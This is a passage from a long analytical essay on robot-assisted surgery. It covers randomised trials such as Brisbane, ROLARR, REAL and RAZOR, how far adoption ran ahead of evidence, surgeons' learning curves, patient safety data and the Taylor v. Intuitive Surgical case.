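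The defence is strongest for prostate surgery in the early years, when the robot was most men's only practical route to a keyhole operation. It is much weaker for operations such as gallbladder removal, where hospitals were advertising a less invasive option that patients already had. Informing patients about an option would also normally include describing its risks, which hospitals could have done in a sentence or two on their websites.

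Relying on surgeons to correct the advertising also has limits. The surgeon often works at the hospital that paid for the advertisement, and may have pressed it to buy the robot. Even a urologist with no such stake had no randomised trial against open surgery to tell patients about in those years.

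## What the trials found, and when

The first randomised trial comparing robot-assisted with open prostatectomy came out in July 2016, fifteen years after the FDA cleared the da Vinci for prostate surgery. Researchers have since tested the robot in surgery for cancers of the rectum, bladder and pancreas, among others. The results vary with the operation and the surgeons' experience.

### Prostate

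*Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy* (Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) compared urinary and sexual function after the two operations. The trial was designed to test these two outcomes, known as its primary outcomes. *Robotic surgery for prostate cancer achieves similar outcomes to open surgery* (Mayor, 2016) reports that 326 men took part at one hospital in Brisbane, Australia. The researchers expected men to function better with the robot at 12 weeks, but the two groups did about equally well.

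Recovery was easier with the robot. Tan, Ta and Kelly (2022), in *Robotic surgery*, report that men stayed in hospital for 1.6 days after robot-assisted surgery and 3.3 days after open surgery. They lost 443 millilitres of blood in robot-assisted surgery and 1,338 in open surgery. The shorter stay is a clear benefit. Blood loss is a surrogate measure, which is used in place of an outcome that matters, such as a complication, because it is easy to measure early.

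One surgeon did all the open operations in the trial and another did all the robot-assisted ones, according to BJU International, a urology journal. If one was the better surgeon, his skill would have looked like an advantage of his method, and no statistical adjustment could separate the two effects.

A trial that finds no difference hasn't necessarily shown that two treatments are equal, because it may have been too small to detect the difference. For their two-year results in 2018, the Brisbane researchers therefore tested for equality directly. The ASCO Post's *Robot-Assisted Laparoscopic Prostatectomy in Newly Diagnosed Prostate Cancer* describes the method as two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose a margin, Δ, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. If D is the true difference between the groups, they then try to reject two hypotheses:

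- D ≤ −Δ (the robot is worse by at least the margin)
- D ≥ Δ (the robot is better by at least the margin)

If they can reject both, the true difference is probably too small to matter. The Brisbane team could reject both for urinary and sexual function. At two years, the average urinary score was 91.3 out of 100 with the robot and 90.9 with open surgery.

Blood tests suggested that the cancer had come back in 3% of men who had robotic surgery and 9% of those who had open surgery. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers advised caution because the trial had no standard plan for treating men after the operation.

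Tan and colleagues also describe LAP-01, a trial comparing robot-assisted with laparoscopic prostatectomy that reported in 2021. Three months after surgery, the proportion of men who were continent was nine percentage points higher with the robot. By six months there was no significant difference. Among men whose surgeons had tried to spare the nerves, erectile function was better with the robot throughout the first year, though this was a secondary outcome. According to Tan and colleagues, neither trial changed the robot's position as the standard way to remove a prostate. By then, in the countries that had adopted the robot early, few surgeons were still choosing between methods.

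### Rectum

Rectal surgery also takes place deep in the pelvis, so the robot's jointed wrist ought to help there. The main trials compared the robot with laparoscopic surgery, which is a harder test than comparing it with open surgery.

*Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion* (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of the ROLARR trial, which involved 471 patients and 40 surgeons in ten countries. The primary outcome was conversion, in which the surgeon abandons keyhole surgery partway through and opens the abdomen. Surgeons converted 8.1% of robot-assisted operations and 12.2% of laparoscopic ones. There was no detectable difference in complications, bladder function or sexual function. The robot-assisted operations took 37.5 minutes longer on average, and treatment cost about $1,100 more per patient, not counting the machine.

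ROLARR found no statistically significant difference in conversions, but it didn't show that the methods were equal. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 percentage points in favour of laparoscopic surgery to 9.6 in favour of the robot, and preventing nearly ten conversions per hundred operations would be a large benefit.

The trial was too small because laparoscopic surgeons had improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

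n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The researchers planning ROLARR assumed that surgeons would convert 25% of laparoscopic operations to open surgery and that the robot would halve this rate. The sample-size formula then gives about 150 patients per group, but the researchers aimed for a more cautious 400 in total, partly to allow for dropouts. With the rates they observed, 12.2% for laparoscopic and 8.1% for robotic operations, the formula gives about 850 per group, or 1,700 in total.

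REAL, a trial at 11 Chinese hospitals, is the strongest evidence in favour of the robot. Its primary outcome was whether the cancer came back in or near the pelvis within three years, which matters far more to patients than conversion. In 2025 the researchers reported that it had come back there in 1.6% of patients after robot-assisted surgery and 4.0% after laparoscopic surgery. According to a summary by the European Society of Coloproctology (ESCP, 2026), 87.2% of the robot group were alive and free of disease at three years, against 83.4% of the laparoscopic group. Patients in the robot group also had better urinary, sexual and bowel function at three and six months, and some of these advantages lasted a year.

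The recurrence result rests on few events. Among the 1,171 patients analysed, the rates imply roughly 9 recurrences with the robot and 23 without it, or one fewer for every 42 patients treated with the robot. The trial randomised 1,240 patients, according to *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer*, so the analysis left out 69, several times the difference in recurrences. Those exclusions are a reason to want a second trial, though they are no sign of anything improper.

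Overall survival was 94.7% with the robot and 93.0% without, which is not a significant difference. If those were the true rates, a trial would need more than 6,000 patients to detect the difference, by the formula above. *Comparative Efficacy of Robotic-Assisted Versus Laparoscopic Resection for Colorectal Cancer*, a recent meta-analysis, covers 13 randomised trials of robot-assisted against laparoscopic bowel surgery, with 2,965 patients in total. In *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer*, Rossi, Huang and Leeds (2026) think it highly unlikely that anyone will ever complete a trial large enough to detect an effect on survival.

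### Why REAL and ROLARR differ

The two trials' results on conversion to open surgery are largely consistent. Surgeons in REAL converted 1.7% of robot-assisted operations and 3.9% of laparoscopic ones. This gap was smaller in percentage points than ROLARR's, but it was statistically significant because REAL had more than twice as many patients. REAL's most important result concerned recurrence, which ROLARR's main report didn't cover, so the two couldn't conflict on that point.

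The trials do conflict on complications and function. Within 30 days of surgery, 33.1% of ROLARR's robot patients had a complication, against 31.7% of its laparoscopic patients. REAL counted only complications above the mildest grade, and found them in 16.2% of robot patients and 23.1% of laparoscopic patients. Sample size can't easily explain the difference, because ROLARR's complication rate was slightly higher with the robot.

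Surgeons' experience probably explains some of the difference. Surgeons could join ROLARR after only ten robot-assisted rectal operations, while REAL's surgeons had to have finished learning, according to *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, found that the typical ROLARR patient's surgeon had done 91 laparoscopic rectal operations but only about 50 with the robot. They estimated how the robot's effect on conversion changed with practice, using an odds ratio. This is the odds of conversion with the robot divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect and a value below 1 means conversion was less likely with the robot.

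| Surgeon's earlier robot-assisted rectal operations | Odds ratio for conversion |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.27 |

In this model, each doubling of a surgeon's experience with the robot roughly halves the odds ratio. The estimates are imprecise because surgeons converted only 47 operations in the whole trial. The trial also didn't randomise surgeons by experience, so those with 100 cases may have been more talented or worked in better hospitals. Still, the researchers planned the analysis in advance, and REAL's results are consistent with its findings.

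The two trials also enrolled different kinds of patients. REAL took only patients with cancer in the middle or lower rectum, where laparoscopic instruments are most awkward and the robot can help most. Its patients were slimmer too, with an average body mass index of 23.5, compared with 28.1 in ROLARR. Rossi and colleagues warn that this makes REAL's results hard to apply to Western patients. But they also expect the robot to help most with obese patients, and if so, REAL may have understated the robot's benefit for heavier populations.

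A Korean trial, COLRAR, is sometimes contrasted with REAL. Geropoulos, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?*, report that surgeons completely removed the tissue around the rectum in 80.7% of robot-assisted and 77.1% of laparoscopic operations, not a significant difference. COLRAR's researchers stopped the trial early, at 295 patients, because recruitment was slow. STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026) reports that five-year survival was about 92% in both groups. At REAL's recurrence rates, a trial of that size would have about two recurrences in one group and six in the other, so COLRAR could neither confirm nor refute REAL.

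### Bladder and pancreas

RAZOR, a non-inferiority trial published in 2018, compared robot-assisted with open removal of the bladder in 350 patients. It was designed to show that robot-assisted surgery isn't worse than open surgery by more than a set margin. Two years after surgery, 72% of each group were alive and their cancer had not progressed. Tan and colleagues note that 24% of patients in the robot-assisted group needed a blood transfusion, compared with 45% in the open group, but that other complications were similar.

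In RAZOR, surgeons removed the bladder with the robot, then built a new outlet for urine by hand through an incision. In iROC, a British trial of about 320 patients published in 2022, surgeons did both steps inside the body with the robot. The primary outcome was the number of days a patient was alive and out of hospital in the first 90, which was 82 with the robot and 80 with open surgery. Two days is a small gain, but blood clots were also less common with the robot (2% versus 8%), as were wound complications (6% versus 16%). Neither trial had a laparoscopic group, so some or all of the benefit may have come from the small incisions rather than the robot itself.

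STITCHES's *Robotic pancreatoduodenectomy is as safe as open surgery and speeds recovery* (2026) summarises the best evidence on pancreatic surgery, a pooled analysis of four randomised trials with 745 patients. Pancreatoduodenectomy removes the head of the pancreas and part of the gut. Major complications followed 34% of robot-assisted and 32% of open operations, and patients recovered about two days sooner with the robot. All 25 hospitals did many of these operations, so the result doesn't apply to hospitals that do few. There were also concerns about bias in three of the four trials.

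### Hernias and the gullet

Results for the robot have been less favorable in hernia trials. The RIVAL trial, published in 2020, compared robot-assisted with laparoscopic groin hernia repair in 102 patients. Geropoulos and colleagues report no significant differences in pain, quality of life or recurrence after two years, and Tan and colleagues report that the robotic operations took longer and cost more. In another trial, on hernias of the front of the abdomen, none of the robot patients needed another operation within two years, compared with 11% of the laparoscopic patients. But the researchers hadn't designed the trial to test this, and only 101 patients completed it.

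Robots showed one of their more striking benefits in surgery on the gullet. In an Asian trial of 203 patients, 5.8% of those who had robot-assisted surgery had permanent damage to a nerve that controls the voice six months later, compared with 20% of those who had keyhole surgery without a robot.

### How far use ran ahead of evidence

The evidence lag is the time between when a technology reaches half of its eventual use and when the first adequate evidence about outcomes appears. To calculate it, we need to know where use will level off, and robot use is close to leveling off only in prostate surgery.

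National figures for rectal surgery are harder to compare. In a five-year Norwegian study, *Lower conversion rate with robotic assisted rectal resections compared with conventional laparoscopy*, surgeons used the robot for 375 of 1,284 keyhole operations, or 29%. In the table, a dash marks an operation without a comparable count.

| Operation and trial | Compared with | Patients | Main outcome, robot first | Year | Robot's share of operations | Evidence lag |
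|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Brisbane trial | Open | 326 | Urinary and sexual function similar | 2016 | US 85% (2013); England 88% (2018) | US 8–10 years; England 4–5 years |
| Rectum, ROLARR | Laparoscopic | 471 | Conversion 8.1% v 12.2%, not significant | 2017 | Norway 29% of keyhole operations | Not yet known |
| Rectum, REAL | Laparoscopic | 1,171 | Recurrence in or near the pelvis 1.6% v 4.0% | 2025 | – | Not yet known |
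| Rectum, COLRAR | Laparoscopic | 295 | Five-year survival about 92% in both (secondary outcome) | 2026 | – | Not yet known |
| Bladder, RAZOR | Open | 350 | Free of progression at two years, 72% in both | 2018 | – | Not yet known |
| Bladder, iROC | Open | About 320 | Days alive and out of hospital, 82 v 80 | 2022 | Over 95% at one London centre before the trial | Not yet known |
| Pancreas, four trials pooled | Open | 745 | Major complications 34% v 32% | 2026 | – | Not yet known |
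| Groin hernia, RIVAL | Laparoscopic | 102 | Pain and recurrence similar | 2020 | Michigan 28.8% (2018) | Not yet known |

The American figure for prostate surgery assumes an eventual share of 85%, so the halfway point is about 43%. A straight line from 22% in 2003 to 85% in 2013 reaches that level in 2006, and keyhole prostatectomy overtook open surgery around 2008, so the United States probably got halfway between 2006 and 2008. The same method puts England's halfway point in late 2011 or early 2012. If Germany ends up with a similar share, it got halfway only in about 2018, two years after the Brisbane trial. The trial came after the halfway point in the United States and England, but German hospitals that waited could have read it before they bought a robot.

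In Michigan, the robot had already passed half of its eventual share of groin hernia repairs before the trial came out, unless that share ends up above 58%. But Tan and colleagues say the robot was still much less common in bladder surgery than in prostate surgery in 2022, so RAZOR and iROC may well have come out before most hospitals adopted it for bladder surgery.

The Brisbane researchers say that surgeons had widely adopted the robot "without previous validation of improved outcomes" (*Equivalent outcomes for robot-assisted and open radical prostatectomy*, Medicine Matters, 2018).

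### The quality of the trials

The trials in the table are among the better ones. Garfjeld Roberts, Glasbey and colleagues (2020), in *Research quality and transparency, outcome measurement and evidence for safety and effectiveness*, found 183 published reports of randomised trials of surgical robots from 2008 to 2019. The reports came from only 76 groups of patients, and two of these groups were each used in up to 12 publications. The median trial had 78 patients. Only 29% had a primary outcome that matched the one in the trial's registration or protocol. A favourable result is much weaker evidence when researchers can choose their main outcome after seeing the data.

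In *Laparoscopic versus robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery* (2023), Kawka, Fong and Gall reviewed 45 reports of trials comparing robotic with laparoscopic surgery and judged only seven to be at low risk of bias. Of the 35 that gave total complication rates, 31 found no significant difference, four favoured the robot and none favoured laparoscopic surgery. Small trials usually miss modest effects, so the 31 null results don't show that the methods are equal. If they were equal, chance should produce about one significant result in each direction. Four to none is therefore a hint that the robot reduces complications in some operations, and all four results came from major operations on the rectum, stomach or womb. But two of the four trials, including REAL, were run by the same Chinese group.

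For rectal cancer alone, Khajeh, Aminizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes of Robot-Assisted Surgery in Rectal Cancer Compared with Open and Laparoscopic*, rated 7 of 15 randomised trials as at high risk of bias and the evidence for most outcomes as low or very low in quality. Some risk of bias is unavoidable because surgeons know which operation they are doing. The risk is greatest for outcomes that depend on a surgeon's judgement, such as when to convert to open surgery. REAL's researchers reduced the risk by having pathologists examine the tissue without knowing how the surgeon had removed it.

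Two earlier trials failed to show that laparoscopic rectal surgery was no worse than open surgery. An analysis described in *Guidance on the Surgical Management of Rectal Cancer* found that 28% of the 71 articles citing them wrongly took this as proof that laparoscopic surgery was worse. The trials had used the tissue surgeons removed as a surrogate measure for longer-term outcomes. Rossi and colleagues note that longer follow-up found about the same recurrence and survival in both groups, so the surrogate measure had raised unwarranted concern.

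### Why the trials came so late

The Brisbane trial enrolled its first patient in 2010 and took six years to produce its first results. If researchers had started a similar trial when the FDA cleared the robot for prostate surgery in 2001, its first results would have come in about 2007, as US adoption was passing the halfway point. Most of the American lag therefore came from starting late rather than from the time trials take.

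Starting the trials earlier would have meant testing surgeons who were still learning. ROLARR's researchers faced this problem when they required surgeons to have done at least ten robot-assisted operations before taking part. A higher requirement would have made the comparison fairer, but few surgeons could have met it.

Starting a trial later is also difficult because surgeons may already favour the new technology. Doctors are supposed to randomise patients only if they are unsure which treatment is better, a state known as equipoise. Tan and colleagues, who are surgeons themselves, call surgeons the main obstacle to randomised trials in surgery. They describe how leading surgeons adopt a new technology early, become its advocates, and see little reason for a trial by the time they have mastered it.

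Patients also have preferences. In BOLERO, an earlier British trial of bladder surgery, most of those who declined to take part did so because they wanted a particular operation, usually the new one. About a third of the eligible patients in ROLARR didn't consent. Seven patients who consented and were assigned to laparoscopic surgery had robotic surgery instead because they or their surgeon refused to accept the assignment.

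Surgery keeps changing during a trial. ROLARR's researchers took their expected conversion rate from an earlier trial, in which surgeons had converted 34% of laparoscopic operations. They lowered it to 25% to allow for progress, but that was still twice the rate they observed. Robot-assisted surgery changes too, and advocates could fairly object that RAZOR had tested a version of bladder surgery that leading centres were abandoning.

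Once everyone has improved, the effects that remain are small, and detecting them takes large, slow trials. Halving the difference a trial is designed to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because sample size depends on the inverse square of that difference. REAL enrolled patients from July 2016 to December 2020, according to Consultant360, then had to follow them for three years.

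iROC suggests that some of these obstacles can be overcome. Before the trial, Tan and colleagues' London hospital was using the robot for over 95% of bladder removals. The surgeons decided that the evidence didn't support this and stopped offering the fully robot-assisted operation outside the trial. A patient who wanted it had to accept a 50% chance of open surgery. The trial's nine hospitals recruited all the patients they needed within three years. Patients' reluctance to be randomised had depended on being able to get robotic surgery outside the trial.

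### Robots for hips and knees

Orthopaedic surgeons are now adopting a different kind of robot, which helps them position an artificial hip or knee accurately in the bone. In October 2026 the BMJ published two studies of more than a million joint replacements recorded in a British national registry from 2018 to 2024. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic hip and knee surgery does not reduce risk of repeat surgery* (2026) reports that using a robot didn't lower the overall risk of a repeat operation in the early years after either hip or knee replacement. Patients with robot-assisted hip replacements did have fewer repeat operations for badly positioned implants.

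These were observational studies, so confounding remains possible. To limit it, the researchers used target trial emulation, which means specifying an ideal trial, then selecting and weighting patients in the records to imitate it. A benefit could still appear later, since artificial joints usually last many years. For now, precision looks like another surrogate measure that hasn't led to the outcome people expected. The National Health Service plans a sevenfold increase in robot-assisted operations of all kinds by 2035.

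### Were the early adopters right?

There is a good case that hospitals were right to adopt the robot early, at least for some operations. If they had waited for ROLARR before using it for rectal surgery, they would have seen longer operations, higher costs and no clear benefit, and might reasonably have given up. Eight years later, REAL found fewer recurrences and better function with the robot. REAL's surgeons had needed years of practice with the robot before there was proof that it helped, so a rule against using it without proof could have denied them the practice that the trial depended on.

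Early adopters of robot-assisted prostatectomy can also cite the trials in their defense. Patients who had the robotic operation had the same urinary and sexual function as those who had open surgery, and they went home sooner. A surgeon quoted in Medical Xpress (2016) argued that equivalence should count as a positive result because the new method had preserved what the operation was for. That seems right for patients who would otherwise have had open surgery, though it doesn't settle whether the gain was worth the cost.

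But the argument supports much less adoption than happened. REAL needed 11 hospitals with practised surgeons and iROC needed nine, whereas more than half of American cancer hospitals had a robot by 2015. The benefit in rectal cancer also can't justify the robot's spread to groin hernias. Early adopters could not have known which operations would turn out well. For cervical cancer, a trial in 2018 found that women were more likely to die after keyhole surgery than after open surgery.

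At 30 operations, the estimated odds ratio in ROLARR was 0.97, or practically no benefit, although Rossi and colleagues believe the trial showed an advantage even for surgeons who were still learning. Surgeons practised on their earlier patients, while the benefit went to later ones, such as those who had a surgeon's hundredth robot-assisted operation.

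## Harm to patients while surgeons learned

Researchers call a surgeon's improvement with practice a learning curve. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* (Chahal, Aydin and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to aircraft manufacturing in 1936. The curve plots a surgeon's results against the number of operations done. Results improve and then level off, and the length of the curve is the number of operations it takes to reach that point.

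### Why one surgeon has several learning curves

Chahal and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of keyhole operations on the prostate, kidney and nearby organs, 55 of which followed a single surgeon. The most common measure was operating time, and others were complications, continence and positive margins. A margin is positive when a pathologist finds cancer cells at the cut edge of the removed tissue, so the surgeon may have left some cancer behind.

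The table shows how many robot-assisted prostatectomies surgeons in five of these studies did before each measure stopped improving or reached the researchers' target. A dash means the review gives no figure.

| Surgeons | Operating time | Complications | Positive margins | Continence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in Britain | 250 | 250 | 300 | 100 |
| One in Japan | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One in Australia | 110 | – | 140–170 | 200 |
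| Two in France | 10 | About 30 | About 60 | – |
| Two in the Netherlands | 150 | 400 | – | – |

The figures for operating time vary so much partly because the researchers set different targets. The French and Australian figures are for getting the operation under three hours, while the British and Dutch ones are for when the surgeons stopped getting faster. Shah and colleagues' figure of about 40 operations is for getting under four hours, which one early American surgeon managed after 12. According to *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery*, operating times in recent studies kept falling until surgeons had done 200 to 400 cases.

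A surgeon's cancer control usually kept improving after their operating time had levelled off. One likely reason is that surgeons know at once how long an operation took, but wait days for the pathologist's report and months to find out whether the patient is continent. The skills also differ, because speed comes largely from getting used to the console, whereas a clean margin depends on judging how close to the nerves it is safe to cut.

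Improvements in margins and continence are also harder to detect than improvements in speed, because each patient's result is only a yes or a no and depends heavily on luck. *Analysis of the Learning Curve of Surgeons without Previous Experience in Laparoscopy* followed two surgeons in Brazil. A straight-line trend with experience accounted for 33% of the variation in their operating times, but only 1 to 6% of the variation in margins, continence and erections. A study of a hundred patients can easily show that a surgeon has become faster but miss a real improvement in these other outcomes.

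The later improvements can matter a great deal to patients. In an Italian study of four surgeons in the review, the share of men who were continent a year after surgery rose from 60% to about 90%, but this took more than 400 operations. An Australian surgeon who had already done over 3,000 open prostatectomies still needed between 360 and 477 robotic ones before results on surgical margins leveled off. But a Canadian surgeon who had done 600 laparoscopic prostatectomies showed no detectable learning curve for margins.

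### What happens when many surgeons start at once

Suppose surgeons in a country do 10,000 robot-assisted prostatectomies a year, and each surgeon's first 40 are riskier than the rest. The number of patients who have a riskier operation then depends on how many surgeons share the work.

| | 100 surgeons, 100 operations each a year | 500 surgeons, 20 operations each a year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning operations in the first year | 4,000 | 10,000 |
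| Time for each surgeon to do 40 | About 5 months | 2 years |
| Learning operations in total | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Total if the curve is 250 operations long | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| Time for each surgeon to do 250 | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |

If every surgeon finishes learning, the total number of operations done by learners is the number of surgeons multiplied by the length of the learning curve. If learners cause, say, five extra serious complications per 100 operations, a 40-case curve means 200 extra complications with 100 surgeons and 1,000 with 500. With a 250-case curve, which is more realistic for cancer control, many of the 500 surgeons would retire or move to other work before they finished learning.

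A urologist could plausibly do about 20 robot-assisted prostatectomies a year. A hospital consultant told the trade magazine Managed Care that the average American hospital with a da Vinci robot probably did 50 to 75 a year, which three urologists might share.

The speed of the spread also matters, although this formula gives the same harm for a slow spread to 500 surgeons as for a fast one. Surgeons who have finished learning can teach others. In a German study of laparoscopic prostatectomy that Chahal and colleagues include, complications leveled off after 700 operations for the pioneer, who had only done open surgery before, and after 250 for surgeons trained by earlier users of the technique. When hundreds of surgeons start within a few years, there are few experienced people to teach them. A slow spread also leaves time to notice problems before most surgeons have started.

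The arithmetic leaves out several things that reduce harm. An experienced surgeon can supervise the first operations and take over if necessary. Beginners can practise on simulators and choose easier cases. They probably improve most in their first few operations, so the 39th patient faces less extra risk than the first. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy as the Institutional Standard* describes a busy European centre that moved from open to robotic surgery between 2011 and 2025. It reports few complications and attributes this to mentoring and a structured programme as well as experience.

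The calculation also leaves out how patients would have fared without the robot. A urologist who does 20 prostatectomies a year might not have been very good at open surgery either. In that case, some of the apparent harm from learning the robot is actually harm from having a surgeon who seldom does the operation. In Taiwan, *Effects of 1-Year Hospital Volume on Surgical Margin and Biochemical-Failure-Free Survival* found that, before adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of a positive margin after robotic surgery were 2.64 times as high in hospitals that did 25 or fewer prostatectomies a year as in those that did over 100.

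### Safety in American hospitals, 2003 to 2009

If surgeons new to the robot were harming patients, national records might show complications rising as its use spread. Parsons, Messer and colleagues (2014) looked for such a rise in *Diffusion of Surgical Innovations, Patient Safety, and Minimally Invasive Radical Prostatectomy*. They used a database that samples a fifth of the patients discharged from American community hospitals. It included 83,892 men who had their prostates removed between 2003 and 2009, representing about 401,000 nationally.

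The researchers used 16 patient safety indicators, which track largely preventable events such as accidental cuts, blood clots and respiratory failure. Accidental cuts and punctures were by far the most common. At least one event occurred in 1.3% of minimally invasive operations and 1.8% of open ones. But the men who had minimally invasive surgery were healthier, and the difference disappeared after adjustment.

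The researchers then compared the two methods year by year. In 2005, the odds of an event were twice as high with minimally invasive surgery (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.7), and in teaching hospitals alone they were 2.7 times as high. The next year, minimally invasive surgery passed 10% of prostatectomies, a share often taken as the start of rapid adoption. At other hospitals, rapid adoption began in 2008. The odds there were twice as high with minimally invasive surgery in 2007, but this result was not statistically significant. Neither group showed a difference in any other year.

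Parsons and colleagues conclude that inexperienced surgeons and teams were the likely cause. The timing fits, and the pattern appeared twice. However, seven yearly comparisons have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5% significance level. The 2005 result also rests on few patients. Minimally invasive surgery made up 5.6% of prostatectomies that year, or roughly 650 men in the sample, so even a doubled rate would mean only a couple of dozen events.

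The classification of operations was another weakness. According to *Rushing to new tech can threaten patient safety* (2014), Intuitive objected that the database had no codes for robotic operations before October 2008. The researchers had relied on general codes for laparoscopy. They reply in the paper that 98% of the laparoscopic prostatectomies in 2009 were robotic, and that misclassified operations would tend to hide a difference between the methods. Random errors would have that effect, but the errors could have created a difference if some hospitals recorded both laparoscopy and complications more carefully than others.

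In these records, the minimally invasive share jumps from 28% in 2008 to 60% in 2009, just after the new code arrived, which suggests that the earlier records missed many robotic operations. Parsons and colleagues instead suspect that the estimates attributed to Intuitive, 70% for 2007 against 14% in the hospital records, were inflated and made the robot seem inevitable to surgeons and the public. Both explanations could be partly right. If the hospital records are correct, the United States reached the halfway point around the end of 2008, and its evidence lag for prostate surgery was about seven and a half years instead of eight to ten.

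Even if the doubling in 2005 was real, it would mean only about 60 extra patients with an event nationwide that year. But the indicators cover only the hospital stay, so they miss incontinence and impotence. Anderson, Elkin and colleagues, in *The diffusion of minimally invasive radical prostatectomy in the United States*, looked for these problems in the records of 7,214 Medicare patients from the same years. Over time, men who had minimally invasive surgery were 31% more likely to have urinary problems and 43% more likely to have erectile problems than men who had open surgery. They were no more likely to need further cancer treatment, and somewhat less likely to have a blockage at the bladder outlet.

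These gaps did not shrink between 2003 and 2009, which counts against the theory that inexperience caused them, though a steady supply of beginners could have offset the improvement among experienced surgeons. Patients' expectations may also partly explain the gaps. Managed Care mentions a 2008 study in which men were more often disappointed after robotic surgery than after open surgery, despite similar outcomes. Disappointed men may be more likely to see a doctor and so appear in the records. The randomised Brisbane trial found no such gaps.

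Robotic surgery looks better in later hospital data. *Comparison and trend of perioperative outcomes* covers 77,054 men from 2009 to 2014 and matches similar patients. Complications during the operation occurred in 0.73% of robotic and 1.25% of open prostatectomies, and the robotic rate was falling by about 13% a year. That decline is consistent with surgeons learning to use the robot. However, the men who still had open surgery by then may have been unusual in ways the matching missed, which could skew the comparison between the two methods.

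### Reports to the regulator

Hospitals are supposed to tell the manufacturer when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and the manufacturer must tell the FDA. A study by Martin Makary's group, described in Managed Care, found that the FDA had received reports of only 245 complications, including 71 deaths, from about a million robotic operations. Some known deaths were missing, and some reports arrived up to two and a half years late.

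The 245 reports amount to about one for every 4,000 operations. If 1.3% of the million patients had a safety event, as in the study of prostate surgery, there would have been 13,000 events. Many of those would have had nothing to do with the machine, so we shouldn't expect 13,000 reports, but 245 still seems too low to include all the serious ones.

Reporting is officially compulsory, but it depends on someone at the hospital deciding that the device played a part. That is especially hard to judge with a surgical robot. If an inexperienced surgeon cuts the bowel with a machine that is working perfectly, the hospital may blame the surgeon and report nothing. The reports therefore seem least suited to detecting harm done while surgeons learn. They are also a poor guide to trends, because a rise in reports could come from more harm, more operations or more publicity. In July 2013 the FDA sent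 Intuitive a warning letter that criticised how the company reported injuries, according to *Rushing to new tech can threaten patient safety*.

### Learning again on the gallbladder

Gallbladder removal is a useful comparison because surgeons had already learned a keyhole version of it before the robot. In a white paper, the American surgical society SAGES (2025) wrote of the robot that "history repeats itself". The most feared complication is injury to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut and can be difficult to repair. These injuries rose sharply as laparoscopic (keyhole) removal spread around 1990, then fell. Surgeons' organisations worked on training until the rate was lower than in open surgery, according to the white paper.

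Laparoscopic gallbladder removal was already routine when the robot arrived. Sheetz and colleagues found that Michigan hospitals about to start robotic general surgery were doing 87% of their gallbladder removals laparoscopically. Surgeons who switched to the robot became beginners again at an operation they could already do through small incisions.

Studies disagree about whether patients were harmed. *Bile duct injury rates higher from robotic assisted cholecystectomy*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, describes an analysis of Medicare patients in which bile duct injuries were more common with the robot. The difference appeared among low-, medium- and high-risk patients alike, which counts against surgeons' suggestion that it arose because they used the robot on harder cases.

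In a study of acute gallbladder disease summarised by OR Manager (2025), major complications followed 8.4% of robotic operations and 5.5% of laparoscopic ones, while bile duct injuries were about equally common. According to Periop Leader (2025), the researchers mentioned harder cases and the learning curve as possible reasons. By contrast, in 2022 data on 59,216 patients reported by Physician's Weekly, the odds of a serious complication were 18% lower with the robot.

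The newest results are also more favourable. STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) reports that surgeons injured the bile duct in 0.27 of every 1,000 robotic gallbladder removals and 0.79 of every 1,000 laparoscopic ones. But there were only 20 injuries, so these rates imply about 3 with the robot and 17 without, before any adjustment. The count includes only injuries that staff noticed before the patient went home. The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) describes another study, which accounted for the severity of the disease.

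The most informative way to study the learning curve is to compare results among surgeons who have mastered both methods, because this largely removes inexperience as an explanation. Painter (2026), in *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more*, summarises a study of such surgeons, who had fewer serious complications with the robot and converted fewer operations to open surgery. Nearly all the benefit was in difficult cases and heavier patients. Leaner patients with easier cases did no better with the robot, and it cost more at every level of risk.

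Together with the Medicare study, this suggests that the robot may be dangerous when beginners use it and helpful when experts do. The evidence is indirect, because the studies used different patients and outcomes, and skilled surgeons may be better at choosing which patients to use the robot on. If this is right, surgeons have to get through the learning period before they can offer the benefit, but they have no medical reason to use the robot on straightforward patients except to practice. At one hospital described by epocrates, routine cases cost about 15% more with the robot, and outcomes were no better.

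### Fred Taylor's operation

The best-documented case of a patient harmed while a surgeon was learning is that of Fred Taylor, who had his prostate removed at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State on 9 September 2008. Justice Owens (2017) sets out the facts in the state Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*.

The surgeon, Scott Bildsten, had done between 80 and 100 open prostatectomies over 15 years. He had done two with the robot, both under supervision, the number Intuitive's training required. Harrison allowed surgeons to operate alone after two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three or four. Experts at the trial said a surgeon became confident with the machine after 150 to 250 operations.

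Taylor was the first patient Bildsten used the robot on without supervision. Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid men who had a body mass index of 30 or more or earlier surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten also didn't put him in the steep head-down position that the company said was necessary for safety. Bildsten testified that he knew Taylor "was not an optimal candidate".

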